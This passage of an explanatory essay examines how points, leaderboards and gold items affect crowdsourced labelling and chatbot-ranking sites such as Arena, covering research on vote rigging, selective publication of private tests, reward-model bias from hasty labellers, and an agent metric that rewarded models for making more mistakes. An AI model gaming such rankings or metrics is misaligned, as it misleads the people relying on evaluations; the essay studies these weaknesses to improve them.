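Some volunteers said they would prefer a score for how closely their answers matched other people's. This would have exposed random clicking, but it could also have penalised someone who noticed what others had missed. Twelve volunteers, for example, organised a search for small green objects in the images. The objects turned out to be a new class of galaxy, now called Green Peas. Neither a count of classifications nor a score for agreement would have rewarded that work.

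### A leaderboard among colleagues

Astronomers on the Dark Energy Survey were happier with their leaderboard, though it had a similar weakness. *Crowdsourcing quality control for Dark Energy Survey images* (Melchior, Sheldon and colleagues, 2015) describes a website where 112 registered users, mostly professional or student astronomers, marked flaws in the survey's images. The leaderboard ranked users by how many images they had inspected, whether or not they found any flaws, so anyone could have climbed it by repeatedly clicking "Next".

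To discourage this, the leaderboard showed what share of images each person had called flawless. Users mostly recognised one another's usernames, and discussions started when someone seemed "too soft". Melchior and colleagues report that the most prolific users also tried to be the most thorough. Such peer pressure probably works better among colleagues than among 100,000 strangers. It could also lead people to report trivial flaws to avoid looking lazy, and many reports did concern harmless flaws, such as short streaks from cosmic rays.

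The incentives increased activity. In December 2013 the organisers gave bonus points to anyone who inspected ten images in a day, and contributions were at least double those of an ordinary day. Over the whole project, a few users supplied most of the 39,213 reports. When several people inspected the same image, they identified the same flaws only 37% of the time, most often because one person spotted something subtle that another missed.

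This disagreement mattered little for finding faults. Users' reports of a strange vertical band helped engineers trace it to a camera shutter that had been partly open during calibration, a fault that affected about 5% of the images in the first data release. The reports were less useful for estimating how common each flaw was. Melchior and colleagues warn that obvious problems were overrepresented and that people turned to subtler flaws as the images improved.

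### OpenAssistant's delayed points

Contributors to OpenAssistant, a project that built a public dataset for training chatbots, had much more choice of task. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote opening prompts, replied as either the user or the assistant, rated messages and ranked competing replies. Each opening prompt started a conversation tree, which branched when several people replied to the same message.

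In *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues explain that an assistant's reply earned more points than an opening prompt because it took more effort and often some research. Contributors had to wait for a significant portion of their points, since a reply could gain many more if other users judged that it wasn't spam and ranked it highly. It could also lose points if they voted it down. The points counted towards daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. LAION, which supported the project, lists in its technical description *get leaderboard* what the system could record for each user, including accepted prompts and the number of replies that others ranked first, second or third.

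Delaying points discourages hurried replies if the people judging them are careful, but these judges were volunteers in the same points system. They could see at a glance whether a reply was fluent, while checking its facts might take several minutes. Although the guidelines told them to put accuracy first and not to rank replies by length, a contributor who wanted points still had a reason to write whatever would impress a hurried reader.

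Moderators had a second list, the "Trollboard", ranking users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received. Kilcher and colleagues call it effective because it let a few moderators concentrate on the most suspicious accounts, but they don't report how many offenders the moderators caught with it. If such a list adds up complaints without adjusting for how much each user posts, an honest contributor who posts often can rank above a troll who has posted ten messages.

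The extra points did not produce enough replies to keep up with the prompts. Writing prompts was so popular that the organisers used a lottery to decide which prompts to continue. Of the 66,497 conversation trees in the dataset, 52,159 (78%) consist of a single opening prompt. The completed trees average 8.4 messages, so bringing the others to that length would take about 387,000 more messages, over twice the number in the whole dataset.

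The points probably didn't cause this imbalance, since they favoured replies. Prompts are quick to write, though, so writing them may have earned more points per minute. The lottery also limited how many conversations could grow at once, so part of the backlog came from the project's own settings. Many users said replying as the assistant was the most enjoyable task, which suggests that effort deterred them more than boredom did.

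A small number of users contributed a significant share of the data, and Kilcher and colleagues warn that this probably overrepresents those users' values and interests. The wider group was not very varied either. Among 270 survey respondents, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. These volunteers could climb a ranking, unlike visitors who vote on chatbots without a score of their own, but some would probably have contributed far more than others even without a ranking.

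### What Aya's points rewarded

Aya, a project to collect training data in many languages, awarded contributors points both before and after it had a measure of quality. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people from 119 countries registered. The dataset contains 204,114 pairs of a prompt and a suitable answer, called a completion, in 65 languages. Contributors could earn two points for writing an original pair or up to three for re-annotating an existing one, with one point each for rating the pair, editing the prompt and editing the completion.

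Correcting someone else's work could therefore earn more points than writing something new. Even so, 68% of the pairs in the final dataset are originals. The project published only re-annotations that changed at least five characters, so contributors may have made many smaller edits that earned points but never reached the dataset. The 68% figure therefore doesn't show that people ignored the points.

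People who reached 500, 1,000 and 5,000 contributions received certificates and project clothing. One person made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic, enough to pass the first two milestones, but had misunderstood the task. Each entry contained an extract of text and its continuation instead of a question and an answer. This looks like an honest mistake, and the contribution count did not reveal it.

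Halfway through the project, the organisers introduced a score that took account of other contributors' ratings:

Aya Score = max(0, *Q* − 3) × *E* + (*T*₊/*T*) × *C*

- *E* is the number of re-annotations in which the person edited prompts and completions.
- *Q* is the average rating that reviewers gave those edits, from 1 (much worse than before) to 5 (much better).
- *C* is the number of original pairs the person wrote.
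- *T* is the number of those originals that received feedback, and *T*₊ is the number that received positive feedback.

The two halves of the formula create different incentives. If reviewers rate everything and a person's average stays above 3, the first half is the sum of each edit's rating minus 3. An edit rated 5 adds two points, an edit rated 3 adds nothing and an edit rated 1 subtracts two. Volume can make up for quality, since 1,000 edits with an average rating of 3.5 earn the same 500 points as 250 edits rated 5. The second half is the number of originals that reviewers liked. A disliked original loses no points, so someone unsure whether a new pair is any good may as well submit it.

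After the organisers introduced the score, contributors submitted more entries and wrote noticeably longer completions. The project had wanted longer answers, and a guideline asked people to expand short ones into full sentences or paragraphs. The score and the guideline both encouraged longer answers, so the before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

Longer entries also tended to get more approval from other contributors (correlation 0.27), but length accounts for only about 7% of the variation in approval (0.27²), and approval is not an independent test of accuracy. Singh and colleagues see the correlation as a reason to value longer text. It could equally mean that reviewers had learned to reward length, in which case a contributor could gain points by padding a good short answer. Comparing contributors' points with experts' ratings of their work would help to settle this.

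Contributions varied greatly by region and language. Asia supplied 58.8% and Africa 27.4%. Europe, Latin America and everywhere else supplied the remaining 13.8%, although 42 of the 101 languages originally planned were European. Aya aimed to help languages with little training data, so this imbalance was partly a success. Malagasy had the most pairs, with 14,597, and Kurdish the fewest, with 79. In 12 languages, five or fewer people supplied all the pairs, and in Zulu and Sindhi a single person did.

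The leaderboard is unlikely to explain most of these differences. People could filter it by language, which might have encouraged small groups to compete, but contributions in Malagasy were among the most evenly spread across people. Other causes were much more direct. For example, a group of 35 volunteers working on Burmese made a strong start, then withdrew because of the civil war in Myanmar.

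### A preregistered test with software researchers

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) asked whether a leaderboard makes people label more, and published their hypothesis and methods before collecting the data. In their study, *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, participants labelled each changed line in a set of commits (recorded sets of changes to a program's code) according to whether it helped to fix a bug or did something else, such as updating a test or the documentation.

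Anyone could become a co-author of the resulting paper by labelling at least 200 commits, agreeing with the consensus on at least 70% of their labels, and helping to review the draft. A leaderboard, updated nightly, showed where each person would appear in the author list. A higher rank therefore earned a more prominent place on a scientific publication, which may matter more to a researcher than a badge.

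Sixty-four people labelled commits, and 45 of those recruited became co-authors. Herbold and colleagues asked everyone who had labelled at least 250 commits whether they would have labelled more than 200 if the author order had been random. Of the 14 who answered, three said no and three were unsure. The researchers conclude that the ranking motivated between 7% and 13% of the recruited co-authors.

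They had planned to consider the leaderboard worthwhile if it motivated at least 10% of participants overall, and they concluded that it was. The result is less clear, because the range extends below 10%, and as a share of all 64 people who labelled anything it is only about 5% to 9%. But 12 of the 26 people they asked didn't answer, and some of them may also have wanted a higher place.

The most active participants did a lot of extra work. The top five labelled 5,467 commits, about as many as the 24 qualifying participants who stopped closest to 200. The fourth and fifth swapped places several times near the end, which is hard to explain without the ranking. But not all the extra labelling was competitive. Seven people stopped after 200 bugs, apparently because they had confused the bug column with the commit column.

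Unlike the Galaxy Zoo team, Herbold and colleagues could check whether heavy contributors were careless. Four people labelled each commit independently, and a label became the consensus if at least three of them chose it. Everyone who labelled more than 200 commits met the 70% requirement, and agreement was no lower among the people who labelled the most.

The design of the task made high agreement easier to reach. The software suggested labels for some lines, so two people who hurriedly accepted its suggestions would have agreed with each other. Participants could also label a whole test file with one click, and changes to tests made up about 40% of all lines. Participants failed to reach a consensus on 14.3% of lines in the program code itself, compared with 8.9% overall. But they often disagreed with the software's suggestions about one type of change, which is evidence that they were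 reading the code.

Two rules probably protected the data. Careless participants risked losing authorship, a much larger penalty than a lower rank. Participants could choose a software project, but the system then assigned them bugs at random and did not let them skip any, so they couldn't climb the leaderboard by picking easy ones. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much either rule helped or how much people would have labelled without a leaderboard.

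### Approval ratings and tiers for paid annotators

Paid annotators also have reputations, usually visible to employers but not to the public. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, employers approve or reject each piece of work and can restrict a job to workers whose approval rate is above a chosen percentage. Some labelling companies sort workers into tiers and offer the higher tiers more work or better pay. Such ratings are closer to a licence than a leaderboard, because workers need to stay above a threshold but gain little from being far above it.

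The threshold constrains beginners much more than veterans. Suppose a job requires a 95% approval rate. Someone with 980 approvals from 1,000 tasks can have the next 31 tasks rejected and still qualify (980 ÷ 1,031 = 95.1%). Someone who has done only 20 tasks can have no more than one rejection. Newcomers therefore have a strong reason to avoid difficult or ambiguous work, while veterans can take more risks, including dishonest ones.

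A rating also limits haste only as far as employers can recognise bad work. If each label pays ten cents, a careful worker who takes a minute per label would earn $6 an hour, while a hasty one who takes 15 seconds would earn $24.

| | Careful worker | Hasty worker |
|---|---|---|
| Labels per hour | 60 | 240 |
| Share the employer approves | 100% | 95% |
| Earnings per hour | $6.00 | $22.80 |

In this invented example, the hasty worker earns nearly four times as much and still meets the 95% requirement. The employer would have to reject more than 5% of the hasty worker's labels to exclude them. Gold items make this feasible for factual tasks but are little help with preferences.

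If approval depends on agreeing with other workers, it can also discourage honest disagreement. Suppose 70% of workers prefer answer A to answer B. A worker who prefers B has a 30% chance of matching a randomly chosen honest colleague if she tells the truth, and a 70% chance if she says A. If everyone who prefers B says A to improve their chance of approval, the data will show unanimous support for A. The employer may take this as a sign of excellent quality, although 30% of the workers misreported their views.

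AI tools make hasty work harder to recognise. Even in OpenAssistant, where nobody received payment, some contributors submitted ChatGPT's answers as their own. The organisers banned those they caught, deleted their contributions and searched for telltale phrases, such as a chatbot's references to itself as a language model. Contributors could evade this search by removing such phrases, and Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some copied answers probably remain. The points system may have added to the temptation, because it gave the most points for replies that needed research, which contributors could avoid by using a chatbot.

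Paid annotators have a financial reason to take the same shortcut. The shortcut is easier to hide when the task is to choose between two answers, because a click contains no telltale phrases. If an annotator asks a chatbot which answer is better and copies its choice, the dataset will record the chatbot's preference as a person's. The choices may look careful and consistent, so the annotator's rating could improve.

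### How a few fast labellers affect a reward model

Developers often use preference data to train a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like an answer. They then train a chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A common reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ, and estimates the probability that someone prefers A as

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ))

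If a share *p* of the labels favours A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). Every label counts equally in this formula, so someone who labels 100 times as many pairs as another contributor has 100 times as much weight.

Suppose 100 people compare pairs of equally good answers, one longer than the other. Five fast labellers supply 60% of the labels and choose the longer answer 90% of the time, perhaps because it looks more thorough at a glance. The other 95 people have no preference about length.

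| | Labels favouring the longer answer | Gap in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Every label counts equally | 74% | 1.05 |
| Every person counts equally | 52% | 0.08 |

The reward for length is 13 times as large when every label counts equally. A chatbot trained with this reward model would learn to write longer answers, even though 95 of the 100 people didn't care about length. Collecting more labels from the same group would make the estimate of 74% more precise without bringing it closer to 52%.

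Random clicking weakens the reward model's preference for the better answer but doesn't reverse it. Suppose careful people choose the better of two answers 80% of the time. If everyone is careful, the gap in reward between the answers is 1.39. If people who click at random supply 60% of the labels, the better answer gets only 62% of them and the gap falls to 0.49. A shortcut that several fast workers share is more harmful than random clicking, because the reward model learns the shortcut as if it were a human preference.

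OpenAssistant's own reward models produced mixed results. Kilcher and colleagues compared a chatbot trained only on example conversations with one trained further using a reward model. The second did better in head-to-head comparisons, with a rating of 1,068 against 979, and slightly better on a set of language tests, but its score on a programming test fell from 0.20 to 0.15. They suspect this was partly because volunteers had ranked replies written by people, whereas the reward model later judged replies written by a chatbot. The dominance of a few contributors may also have contributed to the problem. Retraining the reward model with equal weight for each person would be one way to test this.

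## Public voting sites that rank chatbots

Arena is a website where anyone can compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Unlike OpenAssistant's volunteers, its voters earn no points, so the pressure to game the ranking comes from developers and others who care which model wins.

Arena influences funding, product launches and publicity, according to TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. Arena went from a university research project to a company valued at $1.7 billion in seven months, and some of its money comes from firms whose models it ranks.

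### How Arena turns votes into scores

A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Visitors get free access to many chatbots, but no extra reward for voting carefully.

Ranking models by how often they win would be unfair to those that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, which gives each chatbot a score *R* and estimates the probability that A beats B as

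1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

Apart from the scale, this is the formula that developers use to train reward models from labelled preferences. Arena chooses the scores that best fit all the votes together. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, explain that a tie counts as half a win for each side. Only the gaps between scores mean anything, since adding 100 points to every model would leave the probabilities unchanged. If one model wins a share *p* of its votes against another, the gap is

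400 × log₁₀(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

The formula fits less well when the two models are closely related. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predict. A developer who uses the scores to compare a new version with the old one will tend to underestimate the difference. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

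### What careless and hostile votes do to the gap

Suppose sincere voters prefer the stronger of two models 60% of the time. The table shows what happens if 10% of votes are insincere.

| Votes | Stronger model's win rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| All sincere | 60% | 70 |
| 10% random | 59% | 63 |
| 10% always for the weaker model | 54% | 28 |

As with labels, random votes narrow the gap without reversing the order. Hostile votes reverse it once they exceed a sixth of all votes, because 60% of the remaining five-sixths is half of the total. Far fewer are enough if the models are close. A ten-point gap corresponds to a win rate of 51.4%, and hostile votes would cancel that lead if they made up just under 3% of the total.

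*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) tested how random votes and votes cast for a chosen model affect rankings, using a public set of 55,000 Arena votes covering 64 models. The study recalculated the ranking for each of three chosen models. Replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved one model up five places and another down five, and left the third where it was. Since random votes favour no model, these movements are probably due to chance among models with nearly equal scores. Replacing 10% with votes for the chosen model raised all three, including Mistral 7B from 36th to 29th and Llama 2 7B from 21st to 17th.

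Nobody knows what share of Arena's real votes are careless, and it is hard to find out by looking for disagreement. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear instructions and unlimited time to judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students' agreement was at most 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A filter that removed everyone who disagreed with the majority would therefore remove many careful people. The researchers suggest comparing voters' overall rankings of the models instead, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better.

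### How few votes can change the order

The order at the top can depend on a handful of ordinary votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues searched a set of 57,477 Arena votes for the most influential ones, and found that deleting two of them changed which model came first. Both votes recorded surprising defeats for one version of GPT-4, against models in 43rd and 45th place, and without them it overtook another version of GPT-4. This is a worst case, because a computer picked out the votes to delete and the two versions were already practically tied. The result is a good reason to ignore the difference between neighbouring places, but not to doubt that a model in 5th place is better than one in 50th.

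On MT-bench, where experts judge answers to 80 fixed questions, the same search changed the leader only after deleting 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues think the careful questions and expert judges may explain the difference. But their MT-bench data covered only six models, which also made a close race for first place less likely.

Voters may also manipulate the rankings deliberately. Arena's main protection is hiding which model wrote which answer, but two research groups found that a determined voter can often work it out. Both groups simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes to avoid disturbing the live site.

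In simulations from *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025), raising the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, but the attacker would have had to start about 45,000 conversations because the target model seldom appears. If Arena allowed 100 conversations per account, the attacker would need 450 accounts. Logins and usage limits can't stop a rich attacker who hires enough people, but they make cheating much more expensive. Requiring a login may also change who votes and what they ask, since some people use the site because it is anonymous.

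Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient strategy that could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. It works because Arena estimates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also affect that model's rank.

Both groups warned Arena in 2024, and Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with its developers on defences. Arena told them it knew of no real attempts to manipulate the leaderboard, which is only mildly reassuring because a careful attacker would try to vote like everyone else.

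### Private testing and The Leaderboard Illusion

A developer can also influence its rank without voting, by choosing which model to enter. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined data on two million comparisons, 243 models and 42 developers. They found that Arena let developers test unreleased models under false names and publish only the score of the one they released. They counted 27 private Meta models on the site in the month before Meta released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and they acknowledge this interest.

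Arena disputed much of the study in a published reply. It also promised to label retired models more clearly and to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions.

| Charge | Arena's reply |
|---|---|
| An unstated policy let a few favoured companies test many private versions | The policy has been public since March 2024, and any developer can test as many versions as Arena has room for |
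| Publishing only the best of many versions inflates scores, by up to about 100 points in a simulation | The simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. The real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades as new votes arrive |
| Two identical copies of a model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between | The margins of error overlap, so this is ordinary chance |
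| Fully open-source models received only 8.9% of the data | Open models received 40.9% once models such as Llama and Gemma are included |
| Models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, against 3.3% for the small company Reka | Arena shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users |
| Training on Arena data can more than double a model's win rate | The test used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, with no human votes |
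| Arena quietly retired 205 models but listed only 47 as retired | Arena will mark retired models explicitly |

Arena is right to distrust the simulation. Singh and colleagues give its result as about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. But the test with identical copies supports the argument without the simulation. Both sides agree that the 17-point difference between the copies was due to chance, and a developer who may publish either score can choose the higher one.

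This advantage depends on the margin of error. If the margin is about ±20 points, as in that test, the best of ten identical versions will score about 16 points too high on average. Contestants get the same benefit from submitting several entries when only the best one counts. As Arena argues, new votes after release will gradually remove the advantage.

A developer who tests many versions of a model can find the one that Arena's voters like best. New votes won't remove that advantage if voters really do prefer some versions to others. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of another Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between, and part of that gap may reflect a real preference. Arena regards finding the version voters like best as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. Whether it benefits other users depends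 on how closely their needs match the tastes of Arena's voters.

Llama 4 shows how this can mislead people. Meta entered an experimental version on the leaderboard that it had customised to appeal to human judges, and released a different version for download. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site. Willison was disappointed with LMArena's first response to the study because it did not address companies' freedom to test dozens of models and keep the lower scores secret. Testing unreleased models is common, and LMArena has counted over 300 such tests, compared with over 400 public models.

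The dispute over open models' share of the data is mostly about which models to call open. Singh and colleagues report a share of 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models that anyone can download but whose developers keep some components private. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure of 40.9%.

Access to data matters because developers can train on the questions that Arena's visitors ask. Of the prompts that Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To test the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. On a set of difficult Arena questions, the copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B, and the copy with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were 66.5% and 65.9%, so the training helped with Arena's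 kind of question but not with MMLU. But an AI judged the comparisons, as Arena objects, so the experiment doesn't show how many places a model would gain with human voters.

### Whether old votes are still valid

Retiring models can distort the scores of those that remain. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every comparison tests the same thing, but Arena's visitors now ask more questions about mathematics and coding, and more in languages other than English, than they did in 2023. A model retired early has votes only on the older mix. Singh and colleagues simulated four models competing while the mix of tasks changed, and retiring one halfway through altered the order of all four. They chose the models' abilities to illustrate the problem, so the simulation doesn't show how much it affects the real leaderboard.

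Voters might also change, but the evidence on this favours Arena's method. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes on models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of votes marking both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023 had been.

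But when voters did choose a winner, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the 2024 data as at the beginning. If a site had asked people to rate each answer out of ten, scores would probably have fallen even for models that had not changed. Asking which of two answers is better avoids most of this problem.

### Longer answers and the correction for style

Voters may also choose an answer because it looks thorough, whether or not it is. In *Does style matter?* (2024), published by LMSYS, the research group that started Arena, the site's developers adjusted the scores for answer length and for formatting such as headings and bold text. They wanted to know why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low, and the adjustment changed the ranking.

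The correction adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula. In simplified form, the gap that voters respond to becomes

(*R*ₐ − *R*ᵦ) + *b* × (style of A's answer − style of B's answer)

where *b* is the number of points that voters give, on average, for one more unit of length or formatting. Arena estimates *b* from the votes at the same time as the scores. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a gap of 70 points, and its longer answers account for 30 of them. The corrected gap is 40 points, so A should win about 56% of the time when the two answers are equally long.

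This correction works only as far as style and quality are separate. If better models write longer answers because they explain more, it takes away some of the credit they deserve. Arena later extended the method to emojis and tone, and acknowledges a similar problem there, since answers with a positive tone may also tend to be better. The correction also covers only the features Arena measures, so developers could still gain from other features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival voting leaderboard that also corrects for style.

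Surge AI argues that the whole approach is broken because voters skim for two seconds and choose whichever answer looks more impressive. Surge sells human-labelled data, so it benefits if developers stop trusting free votes. The style study supports its complaint that appearance affects votes. But if most people voted with so little thought, their choices between the same two models would probably be less consistent than Chen and colleagues found.

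### What happens when a site pays its voters

Yupp, which opened in June 2025, let people compare answers from different AI models and rewarded their feedback through a cryptocurrency-based system. Its selection later grew to over 800 models. It planned to supply the resulting data to AI developers. Its chief executive, Pankaj Gupta, said that one person's feedback might be unreliable but that data from millions of people would create "powerful signals" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

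Gupta's argument is partly right. Someone who votes only to earn the reward has no reason to favour one model, so their votes should be closer to random than to hostile. Even a person who always clicks the left-hand answer does little damage if the site places the models at random. Suppose that half of all votes are random and the rest prefer the stronger model 60% of the time. The stronger model then wins 55% of votes, and the rating gap falls from 70 points to 35. The order is still correct, but the site needs about four times as many votes to establish it with the same confidence. Paying people could therefore be worthwhile if it brought in more than four times as many votes.

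The argument fails if hurried voters share a habit, such as favouring longer answers, as the fast labellers did. Paying per vote also attracts people who open several accounts, so a site may have fewer independent judges than accounts.

Yupp closed less than a year after it opened, despite raising $33 million and signing up 1.3 million people. The founders blamed weak demand for the product and how quickly AI models had improved, according to TechCrunch's *Yupp.ai shuts down less than a year after launching with $33M*. The closure is evidence that rewards can attract a large crowd without creating a lasting business, but it doesn't show that paid votes are worse than unpaid ones. A site could test that by paying a random half of its voters and comparing how often each half chose the better answer on questions with known answers.

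### Arena's rules in late 2026

Arena has adopted some of the changes that Singh and colleagues recommended, but not the most important one, publishing the score of every version a developer tests. Arena's policy since April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allows developers to test several unnamed versions before a release and receive the results privately. They can also withdraw a version before it has collected enough votes. Singh and colleagues suggested a limit of three versions at a time, but Arena's only stated limit is its own capacity.

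The rules are stricter for models that are already public. The developer can't stop a test once it starts, and Arena publishes the score after at least 1,000 votes. If the developer tested the model privately before releasing it, Arena labels the score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, which reduces the benefit of a lucky result. In its reply to the study, Arena promised to require 2,000 new votes after a release that followed more than ten simultaneous private tests, but the current policy doesn't specify a number.

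Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. It also gives more weight to comparisons that appear rarely, so that showing some models more often doesn't bias the scores. This weighting widens the margins of error.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists several filters on votes. Since July 2025, Arena has discarded most repeats of the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. It has also strengthened a filter for conversations in which someone tries to make a model reveal its name, which account for less than 4% of votes. In September 2025, it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. This should catch many people who click at random, but it might also catch honest voters with unusual tastes.

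In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-to-one chats into comparisons between two models, and it has counted those votes since May. Arena found two new biases in these votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its maker had also produced the earlier answers in the conversation. Arena corrects for both biases in the same way as it does for style.

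For AI agents, Arena has started to rely less on votes. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models partly by what users do, such as downloading a file or asking the agent to try again. These measures can also reward the wrong thing. One originally gave a model credit for fixing a mistake after the user corrected it, but none for getting the task right the first time, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score. In September, Arena changed the measure to cover every turn of the conversation that can be assessed.

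## Tests of ways to keep ranked contributors honest

Arena discards suspicious votes after people cast them. An organiser who ranks contributors can also act earlier by changing what earns a high rank, for example by scoring people only on gold items without revealing which tasks those are.

### Hidden gold items in a lung-ultrasound contest

In *Expert-Level Annotation Quality Achieved by Gamified Crowdsourcing for B-Line Segmentation*, Jin, Duggan and colleagues (2023) tried this with medical images. Contestants used DiagnosUs, a phone app with cash prizes, to mark B-lines, streaks on a lung ultrasound that indicate congestion.

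About a third of the frames contestants saw were gold items that five experts had already marked. After marking one of these, a contestant saw the correct answer and a score. The other frames gave no feedback. Rank depended on recent average accuracy on the gold items. Contestants couldn't tell beforehand which frames were gold, so the safest way to climb the leaderboard was to mark every frame carefully. Hurrying through extra frames would usually have lowered their rank. To qualify for a prize, contestants had to mark at least 75 frames.

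In 60 hours, 214 people produced 21,154 annotations. For each of 200 test frames, the researchers combined the five annotations whose authors had the best recent accuracy, then compared the result with the experts' consensus.

| | Average single expert | Five top-scoring contestants combined |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the number of B-lines (mean squared, lower is better) | 0.308 | 0.239 |
| Match in position (0 to 1, higher is better) | 0.643 | 0.755 |

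The comparison favours the crowd, because combining five opinions cancels some individual mistakes, while each expert was judged individually. Individual contestants improved with practice but only came close to the average expert. Several of the researchers work for the company that runs the app. The study had no group without a leaderboard, so it can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effects of feedback and of keeping only the best scorers.

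The prizes came to $200, or less than a cent per annotation. The experts' time was probably worth more, since five of them had to mark all 200 gold frames. Gold items also become less useful when repeated, because a contestant who sees a frame again may remember the answer. A contestant would have seen about 200 gold frames after 600 annotations. The average contestant made only 99 annotations, but a project lasting months would need a steady supply of new gold items.

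Gold items can't measure how well people find flaws that nobody knows about. A red-teaming organiser could plant a known weakness and see who finds it, but anyone who searched elsewhere would rank lower, even if they discovered something more serious.

### Gold questions for preference data

With matters of taste, the trouble is that honest people give different answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a labeller who judges a share η of pairs carefully and guesses the rest. If a share *p* of careful people prefer the first answer, and the expert who checks the work is typical of them, the chance that the labeller and the expert agree is

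½ + 2η(*p* − ½)²

A fully careful labeller agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time on a clear pair, where *p* is 95%, but only 52% of the time on a close pair, where *p* is 60%. A guesser agrees 50% of the time on both, so on close pairs the two are almost impossible to tell apart. The researchers calculate that on three real preference datasets, a company would have to inspect at least 100 to 500 labels per person to judge reliably who was careful. They point out that a company that could afford this could have the experts do the labelling instead.

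Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend using only clear pairs of answers that look like all the others as gold questions. They found candidates by picking the pairs whose outcome a reward model predicted most confidently. They then gave 90 paid annotators nine pairs each and asked which answer was safer. Two of the nine were checks, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus. Half of the annotators saw the checks as ordinary-looking gold questions, while the other half saw the same two questions with an instruction to choose a particular answer.

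| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed both checks | Accuracy, failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold question | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The gold questions separated good annotators from poor ones by 11 percentage points instead of seven. With only 45 people in each half, that difference could easily be due to chance. The seven other pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show how carefully people judge close pairs. Gold questions chosen by a reward model trained on earlier labels will also reward agreement with those labels.

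Adding gold questions doesn't necessarily make annotators work harder. Liu, Cai and colleagues show that with more questions the result becomes more predictable, so an annotator who wants the bonus can aim just above the pass mark. The organiser therefore has to set the pass mark close to the quality it wants.

When there are too few checks, one slip can disqualify a careful annotator. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, one annotator fell below the 80% threshold by failing one of three attention checks. Someone who slips on 5% of checks would fail at least one of three about 14% of the time. The researchers also excluded an annotator who passed the checks but agreed too little with the others on one question (0.13, where 0 is chance).

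For questions of taste, Liu, Wang and colleagues prefer to show people some pairs of answers twice and check whether they make the same choice both times. A careful person usually should, even if the public is evenly divided. This requires extra labels but no expert time. However, someone who always picks the longer answer will also be consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the same is true of someone who has misunderstood the question, for example by reading "helpful" as "informative".

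### Test posts in Stack Overflow's review queues

Stack Overflow asks experienced users to review new posts and proposed edits. Because "Janitorial work can be boring," the site introduced a review section that tracked people's progress, to make the work more fun (*Improved Reviewing*, 2011). It also offered a badge for approving or rejecting 100 suggested edits (*A Bevy of New Badges*, 2011). Reviewers could earn the badge without reading the edits, since either decision counted.

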